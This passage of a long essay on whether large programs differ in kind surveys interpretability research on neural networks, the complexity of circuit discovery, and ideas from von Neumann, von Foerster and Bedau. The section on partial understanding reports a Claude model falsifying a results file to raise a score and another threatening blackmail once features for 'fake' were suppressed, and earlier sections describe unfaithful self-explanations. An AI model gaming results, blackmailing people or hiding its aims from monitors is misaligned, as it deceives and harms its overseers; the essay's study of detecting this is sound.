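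They found these frequencies in the weights and in the values the network computed. The network did no better than chance when they removed the frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed everything else. Their account also passes the strict test that no explanation of a SHA-256 hash has passed, because the same few formulas cover all 12,769 possible sums and show how the answer would change if either number were different.

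The account also helped explain grokking, in which networks like these first learn only the sums in their training data and much later become good at the rest, apparently all at once. Nanda and colleagues found that the clock method grew gradually in the weights while the network still relied on memorised answers. The memorised part disappeared later in training.

Similar networks don't always learn the same method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks much like Nanda's often learn one that uses the midpoint between two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the line from 1 to 7, so the line identifies the answer. This "pizza" method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 8 and 2, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock,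 which is on every line. The networks often ran several imperfect copies of the method side by side.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the clock and pizza networks both follow the same, more abstract algorithm. If so, whether they work in the same way depends partly on how much detail we include in the description. But someone who wants to repair or alter a network needs the detail, and can't assume that the explanation of one network fits another with the same outputs.

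*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) acknowledges that researchers chose modular addition partly because they already knew what a good solution would look like. Nobody has comparable knowledge of good methods for continuing a poem.

### From neurons to features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent "Texas", "rhyme" and "Spanish". It can set the neurons to (1, 0) for "Texas", (−0.5, 0.87) for "rhyme" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "Spanish". If only one of the three is present at a time, the two values together identify it. But the first neuron has the value −0.5 for both "rhyme" and "Spanish", so someone who studies only that neuron can't tell which of the two is present.

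If "rhyme" and "Spanish" were both present, the values would add up to (−1, 0), which resembles neither. The scheme works only because most concepts are absent from most texts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons, and choose them so that only a few are active at once. To name a feature, they look at the passages that activate it most.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described a way to trace how features affect one another. They train a replacement for part of the model, which uses features to approximate what the original neurons do. For a given prompt, they can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affected other features and the next token. They simplify the graph by removing weak connections and grouping features with similar meanings.

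*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. The model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". A graph of how the features affected one another showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model may have partly memorised the answer.

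A graph drawn from the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised "Austin", this change shouldn't have produced another state's capital.

Some of the researchers' tests were weaker than they look, because they held the model's earlier layers at fixed values, which guaranteed that features in those layers would respond as the graph predicted. The researchers therefore gave more weight to changes in the model's final output, where the graph's predictions could be wrong.

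### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The model computes this sum along two paths, one approximate and one that deals only with the last digits. In the first, features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer. Because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, the approximate path can be wrong by as much as 4 without causing a mistake.

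The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a list of scientific references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped the model predict this. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their explanation came from simple sums but correctly predicted the result in a very different text, which is better evidence for it than another sum would have been.

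### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for the conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before. The model's explanation was plausible, but it didn't describe how the model had done the sum.

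Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through training that rewarded correct sums, whatever method it used. It may not have had access to that method when asked about it, so a false explanation doesn't prove that it was trying to deceive.

Models' written reasoning can also be faithful. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude wrote out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features inside it for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. A reader who saw only the text might find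 all of this reasoning equally convincing.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, they found only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The graphs also take as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another, so they can't explain why the model used one earlier word and ignored the rest.

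The work is also slow. Anthropic said it took a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. Each graph explains one output token, so at two hours per graph, a researcher would need about a working year to explain a reply of 1,000 tokens. Many tokens would be easy to explain or uninteresting, and AI systems may speed up the work, but for now the method is better suited to selected questions than to whole conversations.

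Studying a model's features can also contradict what researchers expect. Researchers set out to show that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes, but found that after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

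### Reading a model's silent words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), the most ambitious result of 2026 so far, uses a simpler idea. Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to use a given word later. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the model's internal state would affect its later output, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. The averages link every word in the model's vocabulary to a pattern. Comparing an internal state with these patterns gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

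Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the model's layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". In another experiment, they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China" in four questions, and the model gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement worked for all four, so the pattern seems to represent the country itself and not the answer to one question.

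The patterns never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it failed at nearly all problems with several steps. The researchers also replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish text. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when they asked it to continue the text, it did so in fluent Spanish.

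Gurnee and colleagues also tested how these patterns affect what a model can report about itself. They prompted it to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer, and when they replaced the pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". For a larger test, they split a model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens could express and the rest. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, even though it made up about 93% of the representation.

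So a model's reports about itself can depend on what is happening inside it, but only on a small part of that. Perhaps most of the computation for adding 36 and 59 happened in the part the model can't report, which would explain why it described the school method instead. This is a guess, since the addition study used an older model and came before the lens.

The lens shows some of the intermediate values, much as a trace with named variables would, but not how the model gets from "spider" to 8. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, though the researchers are working on longer phrases. Its results for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly unreadable.

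Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company released its code and invited comments from outsiders, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that the research was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with Anthropic. Their criticism is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the technique at least isn't confined to Claude.

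### How hard is it to find a circuit?

A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour. If a language model used only a few hundred of its neurons to form plurals, people could explain how it forms them without studying the rest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much computation it takes to find such circuits. The simplest method is to try every set of neurons. A network of 30 neurons has about a billion sets, and one of 300, which is still tiny, has about 2 × 10^90.

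Adolfi and colleagues proved that for many ways of asking the question, no method can avoid this explosion on every network, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are false. In many cases, finding an approximately smallest circuit is just as hard. Adolfi and van Rooij argued in an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), that this difficulty would remain even if researchers overcame all the usual practical obstacles.

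Some questions about a network are hard even though they concern only its inputs and output. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) examines statements such as "you would have got the loan even if your income had been lower". Suppose a program approves or rejects a loan based on an applicant's answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. How many answers could a successful applicant change without losing the loan? If the program is a single neuron, each answer raises or lowers its total by a fixed amount, so we can change the answers that do the least harm first and stop before the total gets too low. This doesn't work in a network with several layers, because the effect of one answer can depend on the others. The paper proves that the problem is NP-complete for these networks, which means a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

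Like the halting theorem, these results don't show that any particular case is hard, and training may produce networks that are easier to explain than the hardest ones. Adolfi and colleagues use the term "circuit hypothesis" for the idea that networks might compute with small circuits, which is partly a hope that training does produce such easier networks.

A less demanding goal is to find, for a single input, a circuit in which every neuron is necessary. Researchers can remove one neuron at a time, leaving it out if the output stays the same, until they can't remove any more. For a network of 300 neurons, this takes at most 45,150 tests. Like delta debugging, this method may return a circuit much larger than the smallest possible one, but that circuit can still help explain the output.

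### Several explanations for one network

A small network can also have more than one explanation. For example, one network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Neuron P is 1 if at least one input is 1, and neuron Q is 1 only if both are. The output neuron gives 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. But Q is never 1 when P is 0, so for every possible input it is equally accurate to say that the output neuron gives 1 if P and Q differ. Only the first description explains how the network detects a difference, because the second relies on the output neuron detecting a difference between P and Q.

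An experimenter could choose between them by forcing P to 0 and Q to 1. The output would be 0, as the first description predicts. But no input can put the network in this state, so people might disagree about whether its behaviour there matters.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether more than one explanation can fit the same neural network. They used small networks trained on logical tasks, where they could list every candidate explanation. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, circuits with several possible interpretations, and different algorithms that passed the same experimental tests on a network. They noted that this might not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters more to someone who wants to know what the network actually does, because passing the usual tests doesn't show that an explanation is the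 only one.

To check whether a network follows some algorithm, researchers need a translation between the algorithm's variables and the network's numbers. The test becomes too easy if the translation can be as complicated as we like. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved the same year that, under fairly mild assumptions, we can then match any network to any algorithm. They got perfect matches with language models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task.

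A translation of a network's numbers can compute something that the network itself did not. If the numbers preserve the word "Dallas", a translation that contains a list of Texan cities can produce "Texas" from them, whether or not the network ever works out the state. Most researchers guard against this by allowing only simple translations, such as weighted sums. The features in attribution graphs and the patterns in the Jacobian lens are simple in this sense. But a network might represent some things in a more complicated way, and a simple translation would miss them.

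### Explaining how the network learned

Even if researchers could explain everything a network does, they might not know why training produced that network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) calls this learning opacity and compares training to natural systems in which a small difference at the start can make a large difference later. Its example is a simple formula from population biology that gives about 0.53 after ten steps if it starts from 0.51, but about 0.996 if it starts from 0.52.

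A network with two weights shows how this can happen in training. Suppose its output is the first weight times the second, and the right output is 1. If both weights start at 0, changing either one alone makes no difference to the output, so the training procedure leaves them there. If both start at 0.1, they rise to 1, and if both start at −0.1, they fall to −1, which also gives the right output because −1 × −1 = 1. The starting weights determine whether this network learns anything and which of the two solutions it reaches.

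The example also shows what Stein and Raidl call feedback. How much one weight should change depends on the value of the other, which is also changing. In a large network, each weight's next change can depend on all the other weights. Stein and Raidl argue that this feedback, along with sensitivity to starting weights and training data, is fundamental to how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

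Stein and Raidl's evidence about starting weights comes from experiments that changed the range from which a program randomly draws them. In one study, this changed the error on new data by up to 12%, and in another, it determined whether a network learned at all. They accept that changing the range isn't quite the same as slightly changing the weights. They also accept that, unlike weather scientists, researchers have the complete rules of training and can run it again. But they think researchers can't foresee even the general effects of a choice without trying it.

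This is too pessimistic about at least some choices. The two studies of starting weights also worked out better ranges by calculating how signals grow or shrink as they pass through the layers, and programmers now use these ranges routinely. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that a network's width and the strength of its attention affect which method it learns. Nanda's work on grokking explained a sudden change in performance that had looked mysterious. People can therefore explain some features of training, even though they can't predict the final weights of a large model.

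### Is partial understanding enough?

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote an essay in April 2025 urging faster work on interpretability. In a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes, he called our lack of understanding of AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He was optimistic that people could change this, noting that in a few years researchers had gone from studying single neurons to finding millions of features and tracing circuits. He set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he feared that AI might become extremely powerful before this work was finished. His company does much of the research, so he knows it well and also has an interest in its success.

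Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued the opposite a month later. They thought a model with billions of weights might have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also said the field had produced little of practical use after years of effort, and that several promising methods had disappointed. Google DeepMind, for instance, had recently cut back its work on a popular way of finding features, after simpler methods did better at recognising harmful requests. They compared networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, which people study through large-scale patterns instead of molecule by molecule. So they preferred to start with high-level concepts in a model and see how these affect its behaviour.

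The Jacobian lens finds high-level concepts without tracing every neuron, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for working at that level. But its results weaken their complaint about usefulness. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's score and instead edited the file of results. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed someone but didn't, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its original behaviour was less reassuring than it would have seemed without the lens.

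Neel Nanda, who led the work on the clock network and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that he no longer expected anyone to understand a large model as completely as his group had understood that network. He also didn't think interpretability could reliably show that a model wasn't deceiving people. But he argued that partial understanding is still useful as one safeguard among several. If one check catches 70% of problems and a second, independent check catches 80%, together they catch 94%. They would catch fewer if the problems that escaped one tended to escape the other, which seems likely if a model can hide its aims from more than one kind of check.

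His view fits the evidence best so far, because the methods are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Seeing the word "manipulation" in the lens is a good reason to look more closely at what a model is doing, but the model could still be manipulating its results when the word doesn't appear, in activity that the lens can't read.

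## Is there a point at which programs become different in kind?

A page of algebra explains the square-root program, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model writes a paragraph. Whether these programs differ in kind or only in degree depends partly on what we mean by "kind".

"Different in kind" could mean that a sharp boundary separates two groups of programs and marks something important, such as an ability that all the programs on one side have and none on the other side do. A sharp boundary isn't enough by itself. Every program has either an odd or an even number of variables, and nobody thinks that programs with an odd number are a separate kind. The phrase could also mean that people need different methods to understand the two groups. A carpenter can put up a shed without calculations, but people need engineers to build a forty-storey tower, even though there is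 no exact height at which the carpenter's methods stop working.

### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design some of the first electronic computers, proposed a boundary in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. Arthur Burks reconstructed the lectures from a poor transcript after von Neumann's death, for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Von Neumann began with a puzzle about machines that build other machines. Such a machine needs a complete description of what it builds and rules for assembling it, which suggests that machines can build only things simpler than themselves. But living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and evolution has produced far more complicated organisms from simple ones.

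Von Neumann concluded that machines with fewer than a certain number of parts can make only machines simpler than themselves, but machines above that threshold can make others that are equally complicated or more so.

*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) explains how such a machine could copy itself. It floats on a lake among loose parts, such as switches, girders and artificial hands, and carries a tape describing the machine. The tape is a zigzag of girders, with an extra girder sticking out wherever the description has a 1. The machine follows the description, picking up parts and joining them until it has built a second machine. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of the tape, which would have to include another description, and so on for ever.

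Von Neumann guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if there were one or two dozen types of part. He admitted that he had no good estimate, that the number depended on what counted as a part, and that nobody yet knew how to measure complication.

The threshold also concerns what machines can build, not whether people can understand them. Burks explained the machine on the lake in only a page or two, though it might have millions of parts. In many programming languages, a one-line program can print its own text by a similar trick, and a student can learn how it works in an afternoon.

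### Can an object be its own simplest description?

Von Neumann made another suggestion in the same lectures that is more relevant to understanding. He observed that saying what a machine should do is usually easier than drawing a complete diagram of it, but he suspected that the opposite was true of very complicated machines. His example was the ability to recognise a triangle. We could describe a triangle as three lines arranged in a certain way, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides or with only the corners showing. Each addition makes the description longer, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise.

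He estimated that about two billion of the brain's cells do nothing but organise what we see. A diagram of their connections might be shorter than any full account of what makes two things look alike. In a talk the year before, he had suggested that such an object might be "the simplest description of itself".

Von Neumann thought a theorem by Kurt Gödel supported this. Burks couldn't tell which theorem von Neumann meant, so he wrote to Gödel, who guessed it was the theorem that nobody can define truth for a language within that language. That theorem implies that describing what a mechanism does may take more abstract concepts than describing the mechanism itself. But Gödel pointed out that the more abstract description isn't necessarily longer, and might well be shorter. For example, the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers describes a million running totals in one line.

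Gödel thought Turing's work gave a better argument. A universal machine, one that can imitate any other, has a finite diagram. But no method can predict everything it will do, so a complete description of its behaviour would have to list every case and would never end. Simpler machines might be less extreme examples. Gödel acknowledged that this argument works only if a complete description must let us work out the answer to every question about the machine's behaviour.

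We can show by counting that most possible behaviour has no short description. Suppose a program answers yes or no to each of 1,000 questions. There are 2^1000 possible lists of answers, but fewer than 2^990 descriptions shorter than 990 binary digits, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a description that short. The same count works for 100 questions or a billion, so it doesn't give a threshold. Useful programs tend to be exceptions, because people mostly write them to do something they can describe. A sorting routine can produce an enormous number of different lists, but we can say in a sentence what they have in common.

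Von Neumann's suggestion may be true of some trained networks. The network that adds on a clock face has a short description, but nobody has found one for a large network that recognises objects in photographs. One may still exist, and no general method can find the shortest description of every program.

### Machines with an internal state

In *How Recursive is Communication?*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster (2003) draws a sharper distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a machine that adds 2 always turns 5 into 7. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its internal state, which earlier inputs may have changed.

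Von Foerster's example of a trivial machine replaces each of four letters with another. Anyone can work out its rule by trying each letter once. There are 4^4, or 256, possible rules if two letters can have the same replacement. A non-trivial machine can follow a different rule in each internal state. If it has 256 states, there are 1,024 combinations of letter and state, each with four possible outputs, so there are 4^1024 possible machines. That is about 10^616, though von Foerster gives about 10^620. Someone who had checked a million machines a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^23.

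But nobody would have to check them one at a time. If we could see the machine's state and change it at will, 1,024 tests would be enough, one for each combination. The machine is hard to work out because its state is hidden, and someone with its plans doesn't have this problem. Von Foerster accepts that the builder determines how such a machine works, and his argument is about people who see only its inputs and outputs.

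Von Foerster also tells a story about his colleague Ross Ashby, who gave graduate students a box with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states and asked them to find out how it worked. They stayed up all night and failed. Ashby then told them that there were 10^126 possibilities. But there are only 16^16 possible boxes of this kind, or about 1.8 × 10^19, because each of the 16 combinations of input and state can lead to any of four outputs and any of four next states. Perhaps the box was more complicated than von Foerster remembered.

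Using internal state to test whether people can predict a program gives some odd results. A bedside lamp with one button counts as non-trivial, because the effect of pressing the button depends on whether the lamp is already on. SHA-256 counts as trivial, because it always gives the same hash for the same message, although nobody knows how to predict the hash of a new message.

*Mind and Machine* points out that people can build non-trivial machines by joining trivial ones, so the two sorts don't need different parts. We can sometimes even make a machine more predictable by feeding its output back into it. Von Foerster's example is a calculator that repeatedly takes square roots. Starting from 16, it gives 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and values ever closer to 1. Any other positive number also leads to 1. But a calculator that takes fourth roots ends up at 1 too, so someone who saw only the final value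 could predict it next time without knowing which rule the calculator was following.

### Programs that can imitate any other

Universality looks more like a difference in kind. To imitate another machine, a universal machine reads a table that lists, for each state and symbol, what the other machine would do next. It follows this table while keeping track of the other machine's state and tape. To imitate a more complicated machine, it needs only a longer table. Von Neumann stressed that a machine has to reach a "very definite finite point" of complexity before it can do this. Below that point, no instructions can make it do everything that other machines can.

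The halting theorem rules out any method that can tell, for every program on a universal machine, whether it will stop. But if a programming language allows only loops that repeat a number of times fixed in advance, every program in it will stop.

Very simple systems can be universal, so universality doesn't separate large programs from small ones. Rule 110 is universal, and its rule table has only eight entries. In 1972 the mathematician John Conway proved that rules of the same general type as Collatz's can simulate any computer, although nobody has shown this for the Collatz rule itself.

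Universality concerns what a machine could do with the right instructions, not what it is doing now. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop is universal, but we can still predict the result when it adds 2 and 2. Nearly all programmers use universal languages, whether they are writing a payroll program or a compiler. So universality marks a difference between languages or machines more than between the programs people write for them.

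### Behaviour that people can derive only by simulation

Computational irreducibility is closer to what people mean by unpredictable. A process is irreducible if no method can find its outcome substantially faster than running it step by step. Irreducibility would be a difference in kind if we could tell which processes had it, but researchers have only unproved candidates, such as Rule 30.

The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a similar test for a system's large-scale properties in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He calls such a property weakly emergent if we can derive it from the system's starting conditions and the rules for its parts, but only by simulation. He wanted to explain how a whole can seem independent of its parts without claiming that it has powers that don't come from its parts, an idea he found "uncomfortably like magic".

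He illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A square of four living cells never changes, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. After four million steps, it will be a million cells further along if nothing gets in its way.

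Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and sends out gliders. It settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

The glider and the R pentomino have the same number of cells, and the same program runs both by the same rule. Weak emergence therefore distinguishes between questions about a program, not between kinds of program. We know without a simulation that even the R pentomino can't grow by more than one cell per step in any direction.

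It is also unclear whether anyone has shown that a property is weakly emergent. Bedau argues that weak emergence does not depend on human limits, since even a perfect calculator would have to run the simulation. But his evidence about the R pentomino is that nobody knows how to work out its behaviour without simulating it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a similar objection by Wilson, who argued in 2013 that weak emergence concerns only what people can know.

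The definition also depends on what counts as a simulation. A program that works through the Collatz sequence ten halvings at a time skips most of the steps, but many people would still say it simulates the sequence. Bedau also mentions looser versions of his definition. One covers properties that can be derived without simulation, but only in more steps than any human could grasp. That version would bring back the human limits he wanted to exclude.

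People can also learn enough from simulations to make predictions about later runs. Bedau describes a simulated world, designed by Norman Packard, in which creatures search for resources, reproduce and evolve. In one version, a gene sets each creature's mutation rate. Over many generations, the rates usually fell to between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Bedau and his colleagues suspected that this range balanced keeping good strategies against finding new ones.

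If so, creatures that had lost all their good strategies should benefit from a higher mutation rate. The researchers tested this by scrambling every creature's strategy partway through a run. The average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again as the creatures recovered. Nobody could have derived the details without a simulation, but the researchers used the explanation to correctly predict the direction of the change.

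### A hundred times the size

Dijkstra thought size alone could make a difference in kind. In his notes on structured programming, he wrote that any two things that differ by a factor of a hundred or more in some respect are incomparable. He gave the example of a child who crawls at about one mile an hour and a jet that flies at a thousand, each of which can do things the other can't. He worried that readers would see a technique work in a small example and assume it would work in a program a thousand times as long.

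This is good advice for anyone choosing a method. Testing every input may be practical for a program with a few hundred inputs, but it is hopeless for one with 2^64. Some methods, however, work on programs of very different sizes. People have used invariants to prove properties of both the square-root program and the seL4 kernel, which is about a thousand times as long. The kernel's proof took years because of its size, but the method still worked.

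A hundredfold difference in length can't divide programs into kinds. By Dijkstra's rule, a 10-line program is comparable with a 500-line one, and the 500-line one with a 25,000-line one, but the 10-line and 25,000-line programs are incomparable. If comparable programs are always of the same kind, all three must be of the same kind, and so must programs of every other length.

### Clear to one person, opaque to another

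All these proposals look for the boundary in the program or machine, or in how it behaves. Rosenberg thought this was a mistake, because whether people can comprehend a system depends on how they use it and what they expect of it. The same person may understand a system well enough to trust it in normal use, but not well enough to risk changing it.

Rosenberg also disagreed with Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, who had said in a lecture that a system's source text completely defines it. She thought a system also included the people who design, maintain and use it. When Bank of America computerised its work in the late 1960s, the designers found that no complete set of rules for banking existed. Staff had been settling unusual cases individually, sometimes taking a customer's circumstances into account. The designers had to write rules for the computer, and this changed the decisions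 the bank made. Someone who read the finished code could learn the new rules without finding out how staff had handled these cases before.

Rosenberg was right that how comprehensible a system is depends on who wants to understand it and why, but it also depends on the system itself. In the same way, whether a suitcase is too heavy to lift depends on both the suitcase and the person lifting it, and a locomotive is too heavy for anyone. Rosenberg herself observed that incomprehensible systems often have no well-formed theory behind them, which is a fact about how people made the system and stays the same whoever is using it. An obfuscated program may similarly be opaque to everyone except the person who kept the original. Some programs may even be incomprehensible to everyone, but Rosenberg's example of MACSYMA suggests that being long doesn't make a program so.

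### Adding one variable at a time

Any boundary based on the number of variables raises an old puzzle, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap. But if it never does, we could remove grains until only one is left and still have a heap.

Someone working from memory can follow a program with one variable but not one with a million. Some of the added variables must therefore make a difference, even though adding just one never seems to turn a program they can follow into one they can't.

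Each extra step may make only a small difference to whether someone can trace a program correctly. If they get 99.9% of steps right and any mistake makes the answer wrong, going from 1,000 steps to 1,001 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 36.77% to 36.73%. Nobody would notice this, but after 10,000 steps the chance is less than one in 20,000. We can describe the whole decline without choosing a step at which the program becomes too long to trace.

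Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Others think some piles are borderline cases, neither clearly heaps nor clearly not. The second view seems more natural for whether a person can trace a program, since the same person may succeed one day and fail the next.

Programs also differ from heaps because a tiny change to a program can have a huge effect. Suppose we alter the Collatz rule so that it triples odd numbers without adding 1. Three times an odd number is odd, so any odd number except 1 grows for ever, and we can predict everything the program does. If we put the "add 1" back, we get a problem that mathematicians haven't solved. Since one instruction can have this effect, we can't treat unpredictability as something that builds up a little with each addition.

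A vague boundary can still separate kinds. There is no exact second at which day becomes night, but noon and midnight are clearly different. The distinction is useful because it gets dark, the air cools and the stars appear at roughly the same time. If large programs also tended to lack short descriptions, depend on past inputs and have no shortcuts for predicting their behaviour, it would make sense to treat them as a separate kind, even with many borderline cases.

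### Six programs compared

To test this, I applied six of the proposed dividing lines to six programs in the table. For the first five columns, I had to choose one output for each program, and different choices would change some answers.

The outputs are the square root, the number of Collatz steps, the sorted list, the hash, the kernel's response to one request and the language model's scores for the next token. "Apparently" means that nobody knows of a shorter description or another way to derive the output, but nobody has proved that neither exists.

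| Program | No description shorter than the program | Output depends on past inputs | Universal | Irreducible | Output derivable only by simulation | Over 100 times as long as the square-root program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Collatz | Apparently | No | Not known | Not known | Apparently | No |
| Sorting routine | No | No | No | No | No | No |
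| SHA-256 | Apparently | No | No | Not known | Apparently | No |
| Verified kernel | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trained network (a language model) | Apparently | No | No | Not known | Apparently | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. The language model's output depends on past inputs if we count only the latest message as its input, but not if we count the whole conversation. The kernel isn't universal, because it finishes handling every request, but it can run programs written in universal languages.

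The columns for short descriptions, irreducibility and simulation largely agree, probably because all three depend on whether people know a shortcut. A mathematical discovery could change any "apparently" in these columns to "no", even if the program stays the same.

The other columns don't follow this pattern. SHA-256 and the verified kernel get opposite answers on description, past inputs, simulation and length. People can predict the kernel's responses from its specification, even though it is long and has an internal state. SHA-256 is short and keeps nothing between messages, but there is no known shortcut for predicting its output. Apart from length, the language model gets the same answers as SHA-256, though people designed all of SHA-256's steps and none of the steps the model learned.
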